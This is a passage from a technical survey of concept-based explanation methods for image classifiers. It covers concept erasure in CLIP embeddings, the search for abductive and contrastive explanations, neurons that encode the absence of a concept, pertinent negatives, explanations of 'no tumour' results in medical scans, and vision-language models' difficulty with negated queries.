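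For example, suppose embeddings had only two coordinates, with "boat" at (1, 0), "sea" at (0.6, 0.8) and a photograph at (1, 1). The photograph scores 1 for "boat" and 1.4 for "sea". Simply removing the "boat" direction would move the photograph to (0, 1) and lower its score for "sea" to 0.8. Ortho moves it to (0, 1.75), where "boat" scores 0 and "sea" still scores 1.4.

The more similar two concepts are, the further Ortho has to move the embedding. If the cosine between "boat" and "sea" were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the photograph's embedding would end up at about (0, 3.06). *MANCE* (2026) warns that unconstrained erasure can push a representation away from those of natural inputs and damage other concepts. Canizales and colleagues reduce this risk by dropping one word from any pair whose text embeddings have a cosine above 0.9.

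Ortho also leaves untouched whatever the vocabulary doesn't cover. Erasing all 150 words still leaves at least 362 of CLIP's 512 dimensions. An abductive explanation such as {sea} therefore means that "sea" and these remaining dimensions are together enough to keep the prediction.

The second method, SpLiCE, comes from Bhalla and colleagues. It approximates a picture's embedding as a weighted sum of a few words by choosing weights w that minimise

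‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with no negative weights

The first term measures the error of the approximation. The second penalises large weights, so most weights become zero. Bhalla and colleagues used a vocabulary of 15,000 words and two-word phrases, and a typical picture needed 5 to 20 of them. To erase a concept, one sets its weight to zero and adds up the rest. When they erased "glasses" and "eyewear" from photographs of faces, CLIP's accuracy at recognising glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while its accuracy at recognising gender fell only from 97% to 96%. The weakness of SpLiCE is that the sum only approximates the original embedding, so the label can change even when no concept is erased.

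The third method, LEACE (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), uses pictures with labels for whether the concept is present. It rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the part that correlates with the labels, then undoes the rescaling. For a yes/no concept, this removes at most one direction (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026).

After LEACE, pictures with the concept and pictures without it have the same average embedding. Belrose and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of error measures, no linear classifier can then predict the concept with a lower average error than a constant guess. Nonlinear classifiers may still detect it. If half the pictures with the concept lay at −1 and half at +1, and all the pictures without it lay at 0, both averages would be 0, but a nonlinear classifier could tell the groups apart by their distance from 0.

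"Absent" means something different in each of the three methods. In Ortho, an absent concept has a score of zero. In SpLiCE, it isn't among the words used to represent the picture. In LEACE, the average embedding is the same whether or not the picture shows the concept. *LIBERTy* (2026), which tests explanations of language models, uses LEACE only where a value of zero naturally means absence, such as a missing symptom. For a concept such as gender, where neither value means absence, it's unclear what erasing would mean.

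### Searching for the sets

A vocabulary of 150 concepts has 2¹⁵⁰ possible subsets, so Canizales and colleagues can't test them all. They compare three search algorithms.

NaiveEnum tests each concept on its own and then larger sets in order of size. Once it finds an explanation, it skips any larger set that contains that explanation. The researchers stop at sets of two concepts, which still means testing up to 45,150 sets for a vocabulary of 300.

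XpEnum, which they adapt from Ignatiev and colleagues, uses the relationship between abductive and contrastive sets to decide what to test next. In the three-concept example, it could proceed as follows:

1. It keeps nothing, and the label changes to "van". Some contrastive set must therefore lie within {cross, light, stripe}. The algorithm tries leaving out one concept at a time and ends with {light, stripe}.
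2. Every abductive set must share a concept with {light, stripe}, so it tries keeping only the light. The label is still "van", so erasing the cross and the stripe changes the label. Shrinking that pair gives {cross}.
3. The next candidate must share a concept with both contrastive sets. {cross, light} does, and keeping it preserves "ambulance", so it is an abductive explanation.
4. The same is true of {cross, stripe}. No other candidates remain, and the search is complete.

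When there are hundreds of concepts, the researchers stop XpEnum after 250 rounds, so its lists are usually incomplete. XpSatEnum finds some of the missing sets by testing the sets found for one image on the other images in the same group. If a set also works for another image, the algorithm removes any concepts that aren't needed for that image.

### Concepts with a minus sign

Each concept in these explanations has a sign. For ships, one contrastive explanation is {Bay(+), Countryside(−)}. The minus means that the cosine between the photograph's embedding and the vector for "countryside" is negative. Because the researchers subtract the average picture first, this roughly means that the photograph resembles "countryside" less than an average one does.

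With Ortho, erasing a negative concept raises its score to zero and makes the photograph more like that concept. The ship explanation therefore means that the label changes if the "bay" score falls to zero and the "countryside" score rises to zero.

A negative concept alone can be enough to keep a label. For 88% of the cars that ResNet-18 labelled correctly, keeping {Flight(−)} and erasing every other concept preserved the label "car". The dataset also contains planes and birds, so a negative "flight" concept may help rule them out. This result doesn't show whether any neuron inhibits the label "plane".

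A minus sign in front of a concept is also hard to put into words. Bhalla and colleagues compared 71 pairs of antonyms in CLIP. After centring, their average cosine was 0.14, whereas vectors pointing in opposite directions have a cosine of −1. Words and their negations, such as "tiger" and "not tiger", had an average cosine of 0.61. The direction opposite to "countryside" is therefore unlikely to match either "city" or "not countryside".

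For this reason, SpLiCE allows no negative weights. Yet one SpLiCE explanation in Canizales and colleagues' results is {Cart(+), Road(−)}. Erasing a word with zero weight would have no effect, so "road" must have had a positive weight even though the embedding pointed away from it. This can happen when words with overlapping meanings together approximate a picture. Erasing "road" therefore removed it from the sum, which is the opposite of what a reader would expect from the minus sign.

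Canizales and colleagues suggest that negative concepts clarify words with several meanings. For deer, they found {Rack(+), Industrial(−)}, and they think Industrial(−) separates antlers from storage racks. It could also appear because deer photographs probably look less industrial than average. The researchers didn't test which explanation is right.

### The monotonicity assumption

An abductive explanation must preserve the label no matter which of the remaining concepts are erased. For a set of ten concepts from a vocabulary of 300, the other 290 can be kept or erased in 2²⁹⁰ combinations. The algorithms check only the combination in which all the remaining concepts are erased.

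This shortcut is valid if the head is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original label. In that case, a label that stays the same with all the other concepts erased also stays the same whichever of them are restored.

A photograph that contains a concept that counts against its class can break this assumption. Imagine an ambulance parked beside a stack of moving boxes, and a classifier that predicts "ambulance" when the following score is above 0.5:

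score = 2 cross + 2 light − 3 boxes

With all three concepts present, the score is 1 and the label is "ambulance". Keeping only the cross gives a score of 2, so {cross} passes the single check for an abductive explanation. But restoring the boxes lowers the score to −1 and changes the label to "van". The only correct abductive explanation is {cross, light}, which scores 4 without the boxes and 1 with them.

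The single check also accepts {light}, for the same reason. Erasing either the cross or the light changes the label, so {cross} and {light} are also both contrastive explanations. The supposed abductive set {cross} therefore shares no concept with the contrastive set {light}, which should be impossible.

Canizales and colleagues prove that the single check is valid for contrastive explanations even without monotonicity. A smallest set changes the label only when all of it is erased, because otherwise part of the set would be enough. But the proof holds only if the search rules out every smaller set, and XpEnum only tries removing one concept at a time. In the example with the boxes, it can start with {cross, light, boxes}. It keeps the cross and the light because leaving out either one and erasing the other two concepts preserves "ambulance". It then leaves out the boxes and returns {cross,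 light}, although erasing the cross alone changes the label. So contrastive sets from XpEnum may contain unnecessary concepts if the head isn't monotonic.

The researchers used Ortho to test the assumption on ten groups of images. For each group, they took the 50 explanations that applied to the most images and tried each on five images. They then added ten random concepts to the set, one at a time, and checked after each whether the set still worked.

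For abductive explanations, the label stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of the checks, depending on the group. The average across the eight groups with enough images was about 78%, and the lowest figure was for rivers that ResNet-18 mistook for cropland. For contrastive explanations, the changed label persisted in 72.0% to 93.9% of the checks.

Canizales and colleagues argue that their test is strict because it uses combinations close to the most heavily erased state, where failures are most likely. Random combinations would restore about half of the concepts and so look more like the original photograph. That's reasonable, but the definition requires the label to stay the same under every combination, so a single failure disproves an abductive explanation. Most of the reported sets are better described as usually sufficient, although it's doubtful that the sets for rivers meet even that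 weaker standard.

### How many explanations the searches found

The experiments covered CLIP itself and two versions each of ResNet-18 and VGG19, both older convolutional networks. The images were everyday photographs of animals and vehicles, and satellite pictures of land. The researchers grouped images by how the classifier labelled them, for example into cars it labelled correctly and lakes it mistook for pasture.

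The table shows the average number of explanations per image from XpSatEnum:

| Images | Ortho: abductive / contrastive | SpLiCE: abductive / contrastive | LEACE: abductive / contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, correct (ResNet-18) | 548 / 1,602 | 92 / 56 | none / 167 |
| Trucks, wrong (ResNet-18) | 88 / 46 | 45 / 26 | none / 52 |
| Cats, correct (VGG19) | 714 / 337 | none / none | none / 81 |
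| Lakes mistaken for pasture (VGG19) | 10,234 / 665 | none / none | none / 37 |

Explanations may still exist where the result is "None". The researchers dropped SpLiCE for VGG19 because its approximation often changed the label before any concepts were erased. LEACE requires a new calculation for every combination of concepts, so XpEnum reached the ten-hour time limit before it found any abductive sets. NaiveEnum finished with LEACE, but sets of two concepts were usually too small to preserve a label.

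Speed also varied widely with Ortho and SpLiCE. For 700 images, XpEnum took five to ten minutes with either method, while XpSatEnum averaged about five hours with Ortho and two with SpLiCE.

### Which explanations apply widely

Each image can have thousands of explanations, too many to read, so Canizales and colleagues counted how often each one occurred within a group of images. To test whether the results generalize, they split a group into two random halves and compared the five most common explanations in each. The lists overlapped substantially in most cases.

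In each of the four groups in the table, at least one erasure method needed five or fewer explanations to cover every image. When the researchers mixed images from different groups, each explanation covered a much smaller share of the images, which suggests that the explanations are specific to what the classifier did with the images.

This coverage includes only images whose label changed when the researchers erased the entire vocabulary, since otherwise the vocabulary can't explain the label. For CLIP with 150 concepts, at least 75% of the everyday photographs met this condition with each erasure method.

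Sets of one or two concepts covered more images than longer sets, so the researchers conclude that searching for long explanations is unnecessary. But there are many more possible long sets, and two sets that differ by one concept count as separate explanations, so each long set is likely to cover fewer images. A label can still depend on many concepts together even if the exact combination varies from image to image.

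### Whether the explanations make sense

To assess plausibility, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro which words were relevant to each class. An explanation counted as fully plausible if all its positive concepts were relevant and all its negative ones were irrelevant. Plausible explanations outnumbered implausible ones, but many explanations were only partly plausible.

Some of the most common explanations are strange. In VGG19, {Milk(+)} was enough to preserve the label "cat" for 57% of cat images. For satellite pictures of cropland, {Modest(+)} was enough in 96% of cases and {Jacket(+)} in 88%. Neither concept is visible in a satellite picture of a field, so the words probably don't describe what their vectors capture in these images. The researchers note that the low plausibility of VGG19's explanations may come from the linear maps to and from CLIP. An implausible explanation can therefore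 result from a fault in either the classifier or the explanation method.

Plausible explanations can also be uninformative. For cars, {Taxi(+)} was enough in 86% of cases, and for frogs in CLIP, {Reptile(+)} was enough in 94%. The researchers removed words that were too similar to the class names, but "taxi" still nearly restates the label "car". A developer would learn more from a part such as "wheel", although graded measures of necessity and sufficiency may suit such finer concepts better than yes-or-no ones.

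The choice of erasure method also changes the explanation. For the same correctly labelled cars, these were the most common contrastive explanations:

| Erasure method | Most common contrastive explanation | Share of cars |
|---|---|---|
| Ortho | Drive(+), Flight(−), Animal(−), Wild(−), Hunter(−), Farm(−) | 19% |
| SpLiCE | Civic(+) | 47% |
| LEACE | Wheel(+), Barrier(−) | 89% |

With LEACE, erasing only "civic" (probably the car model) changed the label for 88% of the cars. The results probably differ because Ortho preserves the scores of related words such as "taxi", which can still support the label "car". LEACE doesn't preserve those scores, so erasing "civic" may weaken several related concepts. An explanation that appears with all three methods would be more convincing than one that appears with a single method.

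### Erasing a concept from the photograph

Canizales and colleagues used an image-editing model to remove the concepts in contrastive explanations from photographs. The classifiers still gave 96% of the edited images their original label, although one might expect such edits to change it. For a ship with the contrastive explanation {Sea(+), Freight(+)}, Canizales and colleagues replaced the sea with white, dirt or grass and removed the freight. They made similar edits to images of deer, cars and frogs.

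The edited images' embeddings still pointed towards the removed concepts. The researchers suggest that the classifiers infer these concepts from context, so a ship may imply the sea even on a white background. It's also possible that the vector for "sea" partly represents ships, because the two often occur together in captions and photographs. Erasing "sea" from the embedding would then also remove some of the evidence for the ship.

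*Inference Dynamics* (2026) makes a related distinction between removing a concept from a representation and removing a visual cue's effect on the decision. A contrastive explanation describes the effect of changing the classifier's representation. To predict how the classifier will label photographs of ships with no visible sea, one still has to test it on such photographs.

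## How a missing concept can support a prediction

The minus sign in {Bay(+), Countryside(−)} is only one way of treating a concept as absent. "NOT light" can rest on four different observations, depending on the method:

| Sense of "NOT light" | What the researchers observed | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Not marked | No annotator marked a light among the highlighted pixels | SECA's tables |
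| Not overlapping | Leaving out pixels labelled "light" makes a formula fit a neuron's active region better | Neuron formulas |
| Negatively represented | The picture's embedding points away from the vector for "light" | Signed concepts |
| Causally inhibiting | Adding a light to the picture lowers a neuron's activation | Encoded absences |

Only the fourth sense involves changing the picture, and it doesn't follow from the first three, which describe pictures as they are. Suppose a neuron responds to dark vehicle roofs, and the pixels of a flashing light never count as roof. The neuron's active region stops where the light begins, so "roof AND NOT light" may match that region well. But a light elsewhere in the picture may not affect the neuron's response.

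### Building a neuron that responds to an absence

*What is Missing?*, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, is about the fourth sense. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if

f(x, concept present) < f(x, concept absent)

Here f is the neuron's activation and x is the rest of the picture, which stays the same. The definition applies to one context at a time, so a light might lower a neuron's activation in a street scene but not in a garage.

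The definition sets no minimum for the drop, and a drop for one concept in one context is enough. Nearly any neuron with a negative weight will therefore encode the absence of some concept. The size of the drop and whether it affects the label matter more.

A network needs two things to build such a neuron: a negative weight from an earlier neuron that responds to the concept, and a source of positive activation. For example:

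activation = max(0, stripe − light)

The "max(0, …)" is a standard step called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The activation is 1 for a stripe without a light and 0 for a stripe with one. If there is no stripe, the activation is 0 with or without a light, so a missing light matters only when something else activates the neuron. This can also be a constant, as in a neuron with the activation max(0, 1 − light), which responds to every picture without a light.

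Some animals have neurons that work like this. In the fruit fly, certain neurons respond to rightward motion and are inhibited by leftward motion. An approaching predator fills more and more of the fly's view, producing motion in several directions at once. The inhibition helps the fly tell an approaching predator from something that is only moving to the right.

### Why the usual explanations miss it

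Suppose a classifier's score for "van" is stripe − light, and a simple saliency method multiplies each input by its weight. In a photograph of a striped van without a light, the stripe contributes 1 and the light contributes −1 × 0 = 0, so the light can't appear in the saliency map. In a photograph of an ambulance with a stripe and a light, the light contributes −1 to the "van" score.

The first remedy that Hesse and colleagues propose is non-target attribution. They compute the saliency map for a class on pictures of other classes and look for areas that count against that class. This works only if the map keeps the sign of each attribution, which many methods discard.

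Feature visualisation, which shows what a neuron responds to by finding the pictures or patches that activate it most, has a similar limitation. For the neuron above, these would show stripes without lights. But they would also lack trees, faces and many other things, so a viewer couldn't tell that the missing lights matter.

The second remedy is to look for pictures that minimise the neuron's activation. This requires the value before the ReLU step. A picture with only a light has a value of −1 before that step and an empty picture has 0, but both have 0 after it. In networks with ReLU, the weighted sums of Oikarinen and Weng use values taken after this step, so they can't distinguish a concept that inhibits a neuron from one that has no effect.

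Both calculations had been used before. Researchers who design misleading inputs compute gradients for a class other than the true one, and earlier work on feature visualisation also minimised neurons' activations. Hesse and colleagues' contribution is to interpret the results as evidence that the network encodes the absence of concepts.

### The green-pixel model

The researchers tested the remedies on small pictures they had generated, so that they knew the right answer. Each picture had 8 to 12 coloured, non-green pixels on a black background. Pictures in class 1 also had one green pixel, and those in class 2 did not. The researchers trained a network with two small layers to separate the classes.

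The class 2 output had a positive connection to a channel that responded to red and blue, and a negative connection to one that responded to green, the same construction as in "stripe − light". When the researchers added a green pixel to class 2 pictures, the average output fell from 0.22 to −0.11.

The usual saliency map for a class 2 picture highlighted the red and blue pixels, which are equally common in both classes. A reader would conclude that the network relies on them to recognise class 2. When the map for the class 2 output was computed on a class 1 picture, it showed that the green pixel counted against class 2. The patches that minimised that output showed the same thing.

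The researchers also tried an older method that swaps patches between two pictures until the label changes. It correctly picked out the green pixel, but it couldn't show whether the network relied on the pixel's presence in class 1, its absence in class 2 or both.

The output for class 1 unexpectedly had a negative connection to red and blue, although those colours carry no information about the class. A network can therefore encode the absence of a concept even when that absence doesn't help with its task.

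### Pasting patches into photographs

The next test used three networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, including a transformer, ViT-B/16. For each neuron in the last layer before the classification step, the researchers took the 100 photographs that activated it most. They pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner of each and measured the average activation:

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
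|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The least activating patches lowered the activation much more than random ones did in the two convolutional networks, and somewhat more in the transformer. The transformer's figures aren't directly comparable with the others because they are based on the lowest value at any position in the picture instead of the average.

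They also tested the NOT clauses that Mu and Andreas's method finds. If a formula contained "NOT blue", for example, they pasted in a blue patch. For the neurons with such a clause, the average activation in VGG19 was 2.53 with random patches and 2.51 with patches of the excluded concept. In ResNet-50, it was 0.15 in both cases. So those NOT clauses describe where a neuron is active but don't identify concepts that inhibit it.

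The least activating patches cause a large drop partly because of how they were selected. In the convolutional networks, a neuron's activation here is an average over the whole picture, and the researchers chose the patches with the lowest values. Pasting in such a patch will usually lower the average of any neuron whose values vary. This may also be why nearly every neuron showed a statistically significant drop: all 512 in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in the transformer.

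A further experiment is more informative because it tested whether the predicted label changed. For each photograph that ResNet-50 labelled correctly, the researchers found the neuron that mattered most for the prediction and pasted the eight patches that activated it least along the photograph's border. These patches changed the label in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches.

However, a patch that shows another breed of dog also adds evidence for that breed. When the researchers prevented any neuron's activation from rising, the label changed in only 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. So inhibition affects some predictions, but most of the 84% depended on activations that the patches raised. Using several important neurons per photograph instead of one might show a larger effect.

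Encoded absences seem to help most in separating similar classes. One neuron important for "Border collie" responded to that breed, and patches of Leonbergers, another breed, inhibited it. Hesse and colleagues saw the same pattern in other neurons, where the inhibiting patches came from closely related classes. They chose three of the eight patches by hand for each illustration, and the full sets for two neurons contained several unrelated concepts.

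### Removing a bias that works through absence

A missing concept can also serve as a shortcut. A network trained on the skin-cancer photographs described at the start can learn both that a band-aid means "benign" and that a lesion without one is malignant.

Hesse and colleagues planted this bias deliberately by adding a colourful patch to every benign training picture and to no malignant one. They then trained networks with a penalty for relying on the patch:

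loss = classification error + λ × (effect of patch on "benign" + effect of patch on "malignant")

A patch in an image can lead a network to predict "benign" either by raising the "benign" output or by lowering the "malignant" one, because the label depends on which output is higher. Earlier methods penalise only the first effect, so a network can avoid the penalty by relying on the second. A later method uses saliency maps to measure both effects and penalises both, with λ setting the strength of the penalty.

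The researchers compared the networks on pictures with the same bias as in training, on pictures without patches, and on pictures with the bias inverted, where only malignant lesions had a patch. These are the average accuracies:

| Penalty | Same bias | No patches | Inverted bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Effect on "benign" only | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Both effects | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

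Penalising both effects worked best whenever the training bias was missing or inverted. The researchers repeated the experiment with a transformer and with a weaker bias. When the bias was inverted, penalising the second effect as well again raised accuracy, from 0.56 to 0.60 with the transformer and from 0.46 to 0.64 with the weaker bias.

The researchers conclude that their method removes the bias, because a network trained on unbiased pictures also reaches 0.81 on pictures without patches. However, the inverted test suggests that some bias remains, since the network trained with both penalties recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% of those with one. The patch could cause part of this drop by disturbing the picture, but the researchers don't report how a network trained without the bias performs on patched lesions.

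The method also requires knowing about the shortcut in advance. Someone has to mark the patch in every training picture, and the researchers used unbiased data to choose λ. The extra saliency maps roughly doubled the computation needed for training.

### Nothing can be removed without a replacement

The definition of an encoded absence compares a picture that shows a concept with the same picture without it. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that no such pair exists for natural photographs. Removing the light from an ambulance requires filling the gap with roof or sky, which may also affect the neuron. Adding a light hides whatever was behind it. A change in activation can therefore come from what appeared or what disappeared.

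The researchers checked how much this matters using pictures whose production they controlled. Adding a colourful patch to malignant lesions lowered the "malignant" output from −0.06 to −0.73 when the patch was added as in the training data, and to −0.98 when it was pasted in as in the ImageNet test. The direction of the effect was the same, but its size depended on the method. This check is not possible for most concepts in ordinary photographs.

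Saliency maps are noisy, and a negative area doesn't prove that anything inhibits the neuron. Computing a map for every class on pictures of every other class would take too much computation for ImageNet, so the researchers tried using only the ten pictures that contained each neuron's least activating patches. The average negative contribution was 178 for these pictures and 112 for random ones, so a negative area means little without such a comparison.

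### Pertinent negatives

Handwritten digits on a black background avoid much of the replacement problem, because a black pixel can represent absence. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used such digits to explain individual predictions by what a picture lacks.

The terms "pertinent positive" and "pertinent negative" come from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but a doctor will probably diagnose flu if the patient has no sputum or chills. The cough, cold and fever are pertinent positives, and the missing sputum and chills are pertinent negatives. For a classifier, a pertinent negative is a minimal addition that would change the label. For instance, adding a short horizontal line at the top of a 3 makes the classifier label it a 5. The classifier therefore labels the original image a 3 partly because that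 line is missing.

To find the addition δ to a picture x, the method minimises

c × max(s₀ − s₁, −κ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

Here s₀ is the new picture's score for the original class and s₁ is its highest score for any other class. The first term falls as s₁ rises relative to s₀, and stops falling once the other class leads by κ. The next two terms keep the addition small and limited to a few pixels. The last term uses an autoencoder (AE), a network trained to compress and reconstruct digits. It reconstructs realistic digits well and odd ones badly, so this term favours additions that look like parts of digits. The method may only brighten pixels.

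Without such restrictions, the search would resemble an adversarial attack, which changes a label through tiny alterations that are meaningless to people. In the researchers' examples, the autoencoder made the added strokes, such as the line that turns a 4 into a 9, more visible.

A pertinent negative is something whose absence from a picture supports the prediction. It differs from evidence against a class, which is present in the picture and weakens the prediction. For example, in one picture of a 4, a saliency method found that a small curve at the upper left counted against "4".

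A pertinent negative also doesn't have to be an encoded absence. Adding the line to the 3 might change the label by lowering the score for "3", or by raising the score for "5" while leaving the score for "3" unchanged. The "3" output encodes the absence of the line only in the first case.

Dhurandhar and colleagues report that adding the pertinent negatives changed the label every time. This is unsurprising, since the search keeps only additions that change the label. The method also finds only the nearest alternative class. The researchers point out that it works best for classes that are easily confused. A microwave and an airplane differ in so many ways that a list of what is missing would overwhelm the reader.

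*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual explanation, which is a changed input that gets a different label. Methods for finding one can therefore also find the other.

### Adding a concept to a colour photograph

In a colour photograph, no pixel value means "nothing". Dhurandhar and colleagues suggested treating the picture's most typical pixel value as empty. But the most typical colour in a photograph of a ship may be the blue of the sea, which could be part of the evidence for "ship".

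Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, define addition through concepts instead of pixels. For each concept, such as glasses or a moustache, they use a function g that gives a higher value the more clearly a picture shows it. Adding to a picture then means raising some of these values without lowering any. Their search penalises every decrease by

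Σ max(g(original) − g(new), 0)

If the score for glasses falls from 0.9 to 0.2 while the score for a moustache rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the penalty is 0.7, all of it from the glasses. Other terms limit the number of added concepts and keep the new picture close to the original. A generative model produces the new picture so that it looks realistic.

The result is easier to read than a set of brighter pixels because the added concepts have names. For photographs of skin lesions, which had no concept labels, Luss and colleagues used factors that a generative model learned without labels, such as how light or dark the lesion was. This definition suits a moustache or glasses better than hair colour, since giving a blond person black hair also removes the blond hair. The explanation also depends on the concept functions and the generative model, and either can be wrong.

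### Explaining the answer "no tumour"

Pertinent negatives explain why a picture belongs to one class and not to its nearest neighbour. It is harder to explain why a medical classifier answers "no tumour", because there is no particular thing in the scan to point to. *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023) reports that when the model found no nodules in a thyroid scan, the saliency maps lit up along the border of the picture. The researchers take this to mean that the model wasn't concentrating on any part of the interior, but a doctor learns little from it about why the thyroid looks healthy.

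Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, argue that "no tumour" needs no special definition. According to the definition they use, a set of pixel values explains a label, relative to a chosen collection of images, if it meets these conditions:

1. Setting those pixels to those values produces the label in every image in the collection.
2. In every image that has those values and the label, at least one of the pixels belongs to a smallest set of pixels whose change would change the label.
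3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

At least one image in the collection must also have those values and the label.

Suppose a scan is a row of ten pixels, and the classifier outputs "tumour" if three neighbouring pixels are bright. One explanation for an output of "no tumour" is that pixels 3, 6 and 9 are dark. Every group of three neighbours includes one of them, so the output is "no tumour" whatever the other pixels show. All three are needed. If pixel 6 could be bright, for example, pixels 4 to 8 could all be bright, and the output would be "tumour".

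The explanation consists of dark pixels in the scan that together leave no room for a tumour. Chockler and Halpern call such a set a "net". It works if the minimum size of a tumour is known and the gaps in the net are smaller than that.

Real classifiers rarely meet conditions that must hold in every image, so the definition also has a probabilistic version, in which the first condition holds with probability β and the second with probability α. This version has a problem when a disease is rare. If only one scan in a thousand shows a tumour, fixing any single pixel still leaves "no tumour" as the answer about 99.9% of the time. An arbitrary pixel could then pass as an explanation with a high β, and often a high α too.

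Chockler and Halpern therefore propose calculating the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring both to be very close to 1. If half of those patients have tumours, fixing one pixel will give "no tumour" only about half the time, so a good explanation has to cover all the likely sites. One can also limit the collection of images to the most suspicious regions, which is closer to how a radiologist would explain the decision to a colleague.

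The paper contains no experiments. Explanations based on a missing concept are difficult to find. Existing tools usually rank pixels by importance and build an explanation from the highest-ranked ones, but a brain tumour can appear almost anywhere, so there is no obvious way to rank pixels for "no tumour".

*Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis* (Kelly, Chockler and Blake, 2025) turns the idea into a tool called nito. The tool calculates a template in advance from the classifier and a dataset, then projects it onto each new scan, which avoids a separate search for every patient.

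### Showing what a tumour would have looked like

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, take a different approach. They regard explanations based on masking as less informative for "no tumour", since masking serves to locate a tumour. Instead, they show how the scan would have to change for the classifier to answer "tumour":

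1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier labelled "tumour".
2. Take the pixel values from a smallest region of that scan that is enough for the label.
3. Shift the pixels in a small rectangle of the "no tumour" scan step by step towards those values.
4. Stop when the label changes. If it doesn't change, try a larger rectangle.

Many other methods use a generative model to create the new scan, which makes it hard to tell whether a change reflects the classifier or the generator. This method takes every new value from evidence the classifier has already used in another scan.

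The best version changed the label for 85% of 560 brain scans and 67% of 277 skin photographs while staying within a set distance of the originals. The limits were looser for the skin photographs. Two generative methods made much larger changes to the brain scans, and one of them turned different scans into very similar pictures.

The changed scans don't have to look medically plausible. If a small alteration that no doctor would regard as a tumour changes the label, it exposes a weakness in the classifier. Kelly and colleagues haven't yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful. Each image also covers only one place, so unlike Chockler and Halpern's net, it gives no reason to think the rest of the brain is clear.

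### Why vision-language models struggle with "without a dog"

Many newer methods use CLIP or a similar model to decide which concepts a picture shows. Asking such a model directly for "a van without a light" is unreliable, because these models often respond to the light and ignore the "without". Bhalla and colleagues found that "tiger" and "not tiger" have similar embeddings, which suggests the same problem.

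Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026) measured it in *Negation Through Affirmation* with multiple-choice questions where CLIP had to pick the right description of a photograph. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Form of the correct answer | Everyday scenes (COCO) | Second collection (VOC2007) |
|---|---|---|
| Only mentions things that are present | 69.1% | 82.6% |
| Mentions one thing as present and another as absent | 39.3% | 59.0% |
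| Only mentions something as absent | 6.8% | 3.3% |

In the last row, CLIP does far worse than guessing. For one photograph with a tennis racket and no car, it chose "No tennis racket is present in this image" over the correct statement that there is no car. CLIP seems to pick the description whose words match what is in the picture, which makes it less likely to pick a true statement about something missing.

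Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for "cat" and one for "dog". A photograph of a cat is at (1, 0), a photograph of a cat and a dog is at (1, 0.8), and the query "a cat without a dog" is at (p, q). CLIP scores a photograph by its dot product with the query:

- The cat alone scores p.
- The cat and dog together score p + 0.8q.

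The picture of the cat alone ranks higher only if q is negative. But training increases the match between a query and its own pictures, and pictures with the caption "a cat without a dog" have a dog coordinate of 0, so q doesn't directly affect the match. Since every text embedding must have the same length, a nonzero q makes p smaller, and the best value of q is 0. At that value, a picture's dog coordinate neither raises nor lowers its score. In practice q is often positive, because the query contains the word "dog".

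The argument simplifies CLIP's training by covering only the part that pulls matching pairs together and leaving out the part that pushes mismatched pairs apart. Kim and colleagues argue that adding difficult mismatches doesn't solve the problem. Their proof also compares two pictures that differ only in the dog coordinate, but CLIP gives all picture embeddings the same length. Rescaled to length 1, the picture with both animals is at about (0.78, 0.62). With a query at (1, 0), it would then score 0.78 and the picture of the cat alone would score 1, which is the right order. Ignoring the dog can therefore help more than the proof implies.

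### Repairs for negated queries

The results of *Know-Thy-Not* fit this reading. Kim and colleagues built a test in which every photograph contains the wanted object and some also contain the unwanted one. On queries with one wanted and one unwanted object, CLIP had a mean average precision of 63.2, where 100 means that every correct photograph ranks above every incorrect one. An earlier method, which removes the "dog" direction from the query so that q becomes 0, scored 73.2. *Know-Thy-Not* also removes this direction, but then subtracts a penalty if it detects a dog in the picture, and it scored 82.8.

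Pokhrel and colleagues also rely on CLIP's ability to detect what is present. They split a description into the part that affirms something and the part that denies something. For "a kitchen with no toaster", they match the picture with "a kitchen" and lower the score if there is evidence of a toaster. For "no toaster" alone, they use

score = 2c − e

Here e is the evidence for a toaster and c is a reference value that separates weak from strong evidence. If c is 0.25, evidence of 0.31 gives a score of 0.19, and evidence of 0.20 gives 0.30. The method raised the accuracy of one version of CLIP from 24.8% to 82.4% on the first set of questions and from 27.6% to 93.0% on the second. These results depend partly on comparing the answer options with one another, which isn't possible when there is only a single statement to judge.

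Other researchers change the model or the prompt. *HANCLIP* (2026) reports that many modern models perform close to chance on queries with negation, and improves several of them by training them further. *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (2026) aims to improve how vision-language models handle negation using only prompting.

When labelling concepts, the simplest way to avoid negated queries is to ask the model whether there is a light and work out "NOT light" from the answer. This only works when the question is whether an object exists. Pokhrel and colleagues distinguish denying that an object exists from denying an attribute, an event or a relation, as in "a fruit not in a bowl". Detecting both the fruit and the bowl doesn't establish whether the fruit is in the bowl.

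## Choosing how fine the concepts should be

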